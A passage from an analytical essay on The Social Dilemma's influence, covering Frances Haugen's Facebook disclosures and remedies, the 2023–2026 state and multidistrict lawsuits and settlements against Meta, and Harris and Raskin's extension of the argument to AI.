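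Facebook's ranking also used "downstream" MSI, an estimate of the responses a post would draw as people passed it on. If this estimate added 2 points to the political post's score and 0.1 to the photo's, the scores would rise to 3.5 and 0.7. The political post would then have five times the photo's score, up from two and a half times.

According to Haugen, the documents showed that Zuckerberg received a list of "soft interventions" in April 2020, changes that would slow the spread of harmful posts without deleting any. One was to remove downstream MSI (meaningful social interactions). She said Zuckerberg declined to remove it, even just in countries at risk of violence, if that would lower the overall MSI figure. That summer Facebook removed it for health and civic posts, but only where its software recognised them, and Haugen said the software missed 80 to 90 per cent of them.

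Haugen was less sure why Zuckerberg had made his decision. She and Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter, had read about a hundred pages on how downstream MSI spread hate speech and misinformation, and they wondered why anyone would keep it. Their best theory was that employees' bonuses depended on MSI. She told the senators that this was only their interpretation.

Her account makes Facebook's earlier defence much less reassuring. Zuckerberg and Bickert had both talked about time, but a team with no target for time can still pursue a measure that rewards provocation. Haugen also gave a commercial reason for the 2018 change. Facebook had found that people who received more likes, comments and reshares posted more, which gave other users more to look at and the company more space for advertisements. She added that in Facebook's own research, users said the change had made the site less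 meaningful.

### The remedies she proposed

Reviewers had disagreed about what policy, if any, the film was promoting. Haugen's proposals were much more specific. Above all, she wanted outsiders to be able to see how Facebook works. She proposed giving independent researchers access to its data, with privacy protections, and creating a federal agency that would employ former employees of such companies who could interpret their experiments. She compared the existing situation to regulating cars only by watching them drive down the highway.

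She also asked Congress to change Section 230 so that platforms could be liable for how their algorithms rank content. She argued that a company has limited control over what its users write but full control over its ranking, and predicted that Facebook would give up engagement-based ranking if the law changed. A court might struggle to apply her distinction, because the harm from promoting a post usually depends on what the post contains. Haugen did not think the change would be enough by itself. She also urged caution at a House hearing that December, citing the unintended consequences of an earlier revision, according to PBS's *House hearing on social media reforms with Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen* (2021).

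Haugen also suggested smaller changes to the product. Facebook could show posts in chronological order, with some demotion of spam, and make people open a link before resharing it. Neither change requires anyone to decide which opinions are acceptable, and she thought they would also help in countries whose languages Facebook's moderation software did not cover. She supported a minimum age of 16 or 18 and a ban on advertising targeted at children.

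Haugen doubted some popular proposals. She worried that if users could choose between a chronological feed and an engagement-based one, many would pick the more addictive one. She said hiding like counts would do little to stop teenagers comparing themselves with others, because internal research found that comments had the same effect. She also opposed breaking up the company. She said advertisers would probably follow Instagram, and Facebook would keep ranking posts the same way with less money for safety.

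### Facebook's reply

The week before Haugen's hearing, Facebook's global head of safety, Antigone Davis, told the same subcommittee that the research was "not a bombshell". During the hearing, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone posted that Haugen had not worked on child safety or Instagram and had no direct knowledge of these issues from her job. Senator Marsha Blackburn read his message aloud and invited him to testify under oath.

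Stone was right about Haugen's job, and Haugen had already said several times that she did not work on teenagers' mental health. She had read the research, which was open to any employee. Her role is a reason to give less weight to her opinions about teenagers, but not to the documents, which came from Facebook's own specialists.

### Recollection, drama and internal research

The documents gave Haugen an advantage over the people in the film. Facebook could dismiss Kendall's knowledge as years out of date and Harris as someone who had never worked there. It could not easily dismiss its own recent research, though it disputed how others interpreted it.

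The 94 per cent figure for hate speech in Facebook's rebuttal covered only posts that the company removed. Haugen said Facebook caught only 3 to 5 per cent of all the hate speech on the site. Her figure, which the film's interviewees did not have, is much more useful for judging how safe the site was.

Haugen's account also corrects the film's control-room scenes. She said she did not think Facebook had ever set out to promote divisive content. She described a company with little hierarchy, where "many, many people running in parallel" tried to raise the same number and nobody took responsibility for the result. Such a company would be harder to dramatise, but it is much closer to what the film's own experts describe.

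Haugen's evidence was weaker on whether social media causes mental illness. Facebook's researchers had strong evidence of what its software recommended. They repeated a test in which an account interested in healthy recipes soon received content promoting anorexia. But much of the research on wellbeing recorded what teenagers said about themselves. In one study, 5 to 6 per cent of 14-year-olds said both that they could not control their use and that it was harming their health or schoolwork. Haugen guessed that the true rate of addiction was probably far higher.

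Senators sometimes made the findings sound worse than they were. Ted Cruz said that 13 per cent of British Instagram users and 6 per cent of American users traced a desire to kill themselves to the app. Those percentages applied only to teenagers who had reported suicidal thoughts, and were based on what those teenagers believed had caused them. Haugen accepted his description.

When Senator Dan Sullivan asked whether social media was helping to drive up teenage suicide and depression, Haugen referred to a "broad swath of research" without naming a study. She also asked why, if Instagram was so good for children, the previous ten years had not been a golden age for their mental health. Her argument from timing has the same weakness as the one Jonathan Haidt makes in the film.

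## Lawsuits and laws credited to the film

The largest claims for the film's influence come from the Center for Humane Technology. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta, Facebook's parent company. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can sue companies under consumer protection law. The Center says these officials "directly cited" *The Social Dilemma* as a catalyst. It also says the film helped spur the federal multidistrict litigation over addictive design, in which one judge handles the pretrial work for many similar lawsuits, and that people "routinely" cite the film as a reason for new state and local policies.

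The Center has an interest in the film getting credit. It began working with Orlowski on the film in 2018, and its account of the film's legacy ends with a request for donations. The account does not quote any attorney general or name any law or legislator. It credits the film with activating "the Parents for Safe Online Spaces (SOS) and TK". "TK" is an editor's placeholder, here for an example the Center had not filled in when it published the account.

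### What the attorneys general said

Phil Weiser, who helped lead the 2023 suit, is the attorney general of Colorado. Exposure Labs is based there, so he would be a natural person to credit the film. On the day of the filing, he said in a PBS interview by Sy and Dubnow that several attorneys general had begun looking at social media and young people's mental health in the summer of 2021. He said their work "accelerated" after Haugen's testimony and "the documentary she released".

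Haugen released documents, not a documentary. Weiser may have said "documents", since PBS warns that its transcripts may contain errors, or he may have confused her disclosures with the film. Either way, he was talking about Haugen and did not name *The Social Dilemma*. If the Center's claim is based on this remark, "directly cited" is much too strong.

The film could have helped to interest Weiser in Facebook. In May 2021, eight months after the film's release on Netflix and five months before Haugen testified, he pressed Facebook about its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado joins multistate investigation of potential misconduct by Facebook that harms children*. But he had other reasons to look at the company, since he was also suing Google and Facebook under antitrust law and had urged Congress to empower a regulator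 for social media.

Other states pointed to different sources. The Tennessee Attorney General's *TN AG Skrmetti Leads Coalition in Filing Lawsuits against Big Tech Giant* (2023) attributes the charge that Meta made its platforms deliberately addictive to public sources, "including information from former Meta employees". That description would fit both the film and Haugen's disclosures. In the Virginia Attorney General's announcement, Jason Miyares used the Surgeon General's phrase "youth mental health crisis". *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) traces the investigation to newspaper reports, beginning with the Wall Street Journal's in 2021. MLex (2026) reported that by August 2026 Weiser was describing a "through-line" from the case to the states' earlier suits against tobacco companies.

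The states sued Meta for deceiving consumers and for collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Parts of their 233-page complaint sound like the film, such as the accusation that Meta used technology to "entice, engage and ultimately ensnare young people". But to prove deception, the states had to show what Meta knew while it was telling the public that its products were safe. That evidence could come from Haugen's documents but not from the film. Weiser cited Meta's internal research when he explained the suit to PBS.

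### A lawsuit about design

The Center's claim about the multidistrict litigation is more plausible, because the lawyers' main argument resembles the film's. Such suits had to get past Section 230 and court rulings that treat a platform's choices about which posts to show as a form of protected speech. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) explains how lawyers in a parallel set of California cases did so. They relied on product liability law, under which a manufacturer can be responsible for a defective product, and argued that features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and beauty filters were the defect. A court can examine those features without deciding whether any particular post was lawful.

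The resemblance is not evidence that the film inspired the lawyers. Harris had been criticising these features for years before the film came out, and the federal litigation began in 2022, after Haugen's disclosures. The school districts' *Plaintiffs' First Amended Master Complaint* (2024) also covers matters outside the film's main argument, including the spread of child sexual abuse material and Meta's alleged failure to warn of dangers.

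The plaintiffs also had to prove more than the film argues. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bansal (2026), in *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles*, that ample evidence showed Meta had sought engagement and that nobody disputed this. The open questions were whether Meta had intentionally addicted users in a way the law recognises, and whether this had caused the harm. He expected experts to argue over whether "social media addiction" exists in law and how much of a person's illness to attribute to other causes.

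### The verdicts and settlements of 2026

A 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. was the plaintiff in the first of the California cases to reach a jury. She said she had started using social media at six, and that her body-image problems, depression and suicidal thoughts grew worse after she became hooked. TikTok and Snap settled, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants. Meta's lawyer told jurors that her health records indicated a troubled childhood and that social media had been a creative outlet for her.

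On 25 March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed her, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). A verdict in New Mexico's case against Meta had come the day before, and campaigners celebrated the two together. The Los Angeles case was a bellwether for about 1,600 others, meaning a test case that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. The jury was deciding what had happened to one person, so the verdict does not establish that social media harms teenagers in general.

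In the federal litigation, the judge chose six school districts' cases as bellwethers. Snap, YouTube, TikTok and then Meta settled the first, from Kentucky, before trial in May 2026 for a total of $27 million, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports. The next, from Tucson, is due for trial in early 2027. The companies also appealed before any trial had taken place. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed the appeal as premature, which let more than 3,000 lawsuits continue.

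Tennessee's separate suit against Meta went to trial in state court on 20 July 2026. The states' federal case followed in Oakland in August, with four states presenting their claims. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) describes Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, as a central witness for the states. Béjar testified that the culture Zuckerberg had created made it "practically impossible" to deliver wellbeing and safety features.

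The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'* reports that in one of Meta's internal surveys, 27 per cent of the 13- to 15-year-olds surveyed had seen bullying on the platform within a single week and 8.4 per cent had seen content about self-harm. The states and Meta both quoted another internal survey, on how the apps made teenagers feel. The states emphasised the one in five who felt worse after using them, while Meta emphasised the 41 per cent who felt positive.

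The jury never had to choose between these readings, because on 26 August 2026, about a week into the trial, the states announced that Meta would pay about $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) takes its figure from court records. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* puts the total at $17.1 billion and reports that the judge approved the deal with the 29 states in the federal case. The sum is roughly Meta's average monthly revenue in 2025.

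Meta also agreed to change its products for children. It will put a hard cap on daily use, stop push notifications during school hours, check ages more rigorously and limit the display of "like" counts. The film criticises two of the features affected, notifications and likes. But none of the terms Ortutay reports would change the advertising business model, which the film treats as the root of the problem.

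### Zuckerberg's goals for time spent

The 2026 trials also produced evidence on whether Facebook gave its staff goals for how much time users spent on the platform. Zuckerberg had told Graham in 2020 that the News Feed team had no such goals.

In Los Angeles, the plaintiff's lawyer Mark Lanier showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by double-digit percentages, Cyprus Mail (2026) reports. In one, the goal for 2016 was a 12 per cent increase, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). In the New Mexico case, Zuckerberg conceded that he had at first set goals for increasing teenagers' time on the platform, Fortune (2026) reported.

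Education Week (2026) reported that the documents seemed to contradict what Zuckerberg had told Congress. But Lanier was asking about a 2024 hearing, not the exchange with Graham. Zuckerberg said that the company used to have such goals but had dropped them, and that his testimony had been accurate. His 2020 answer was in the present tense and concerned one team, so emails from five years earlier do not prove it false.

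The emails are stronger evidence against Facebook's rebuttal of the film, in which the company dismissed the interviewees' knowledge as out of date. Tim Kendall left Facebook around 2010, and the emails show that Zuckerberg was still setting targets for time spent at least four years later.

The evidence about YouTube is more dramatic but weaker. In May 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyer Rachel Lanier, in *Written Testimony* (2026), told the Senate that a 2012 email chain revealed YouTube's internal goal as "not viewership, it's viewer addiction". The emails were about a review of an app for video creators, so one striking phrase in them is weak proof of the whole company's aim.

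### What Congress has passed

At Graham's 2020 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal called a law against sex trafficking "the only successful revision so far" to Section 230, according to Rev's transcript. That law dates from 2018, two years before the film. Section 230 still protected platforms when the Los Angeles trial opened in 2026.

Congress has been slow on children's safety as well. The Kids Online Safety Act, which would make companies accountable for their design choices, had not become law by February 2026. Another bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, was still pending on 26 May. That day Weiser joined other attorneys general in opposing it because it would override many state laws on online harm to minors, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Phil Weiser joins coalition opposing KIDS Act* (2026). Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025,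 but that law covers intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, not software that ranks posts to hold attention.

Some states have gone further. Florida, for example, has prohibited platforms from accepting users under 14, and the industry's trade groups are challenging the law in court. The Center mentions social media bans at schools and "age-appropriate design codes", which require companies to consider children when they design a service. To show that the film motivated such measures, the Center would need to identify sponsors who said it did.

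### Other explanations

Haugen's disclosures are the best-documented influence on the states' suit. Weiser named her when he explained the suit, and her documents supplied the kind of evidence a deception case needs. The film may have made officials and the public more willing to listen to her. The Center makes a similar claim, that the film "laid the cultural groundwork" for legal action, but neither court papers nor the order of events can confirm or refute it.

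Bereaved parents have a strong claim to have influenced the debate in Congress. At a Senate hearing in 2024, Zuckerberg apologised to parents who said social media had harmed their children. Some parents queued early in the morning for seats at his Los Angeles trial. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, called on Congress to honour its promises to grieving parents by passing the Kids Online Safety Act. The Center counts one parents' organisation among the film's achievements. The film may have given some of these parents an explanation for what had happened to their children, but they already had a reason to campaign.

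Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* came out in March 2024, too late to have prompted the 2023 suits, but it could have encouraged later measures such as school phone bans. Its influence is hard to separate from the film's, because Haidt is one of the film's interviewees and many people will have come across his argument in both.

Surgeon General advisories gave officials a government source to quote. In September 2024, 42 attorneys general asked Congress to require a Surgeon General's warning on every platform driven by algorithms. The Colorado Attorney General's *Bipartisan coalition of attorneys general call for Congress to require surgeon general* (2024) reports that the attorneys general cited research on psychological harm and criticised infinite scrolling, constant notifications and algorithmic recommendations. The film criticises the same features, but by 2024 officials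 could have learned about them from many other sources.

The House Subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce's *Documents for the record* (2024) lists 41 items entered at an April hearing on privacy and children's safety. They include testimony by Haugen, Haidt and Béjar, the Surgeon General's advisory on social media and three Wall Street Journal articles about Facebook, but not *The Social Dilemma*. This is only weak evidence against the film's influence, since members usually submit letters, articles and reports, and Representative Kathy Castor supplied most of the items on children. But it suggests that members who wanted evidence had better sources to cite by then.

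HHS's *Surgeon General's Warning on the Harms of Screen Use* (2026) comes close to the film's analysis. Its glossary defines "engagement-based design" as profit-driven or manipulative design that competes for users' attention. But it is clearer than the film about the limits of the science, describing most of the evidence as observational and the findings as mixed. It still recommends acting, on the principle that precautions should not wait for complete proof.

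### From social media to AI

Harris and Raskin applied the film's argument to artificial intelligence in "The AI Dilemma", a talk they gave in March 2023. They described social media as humanity's first contact with AI, because software was already choosing what billions of people saw. They warned that companies racing to release language models were repeating the mistakes social media companies had made in competing for attention.

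The comparison works better for competition than for advertising. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions has less need to keep people using its product than one that sells advertisements, though it may still release something too early in response to a rival's new product. Companion chatbots are closer to the film's subject, since they depend on people coming back to talk. The 2026 advisory lists them among the emerging risks to young people's mental and physical wellbeing.
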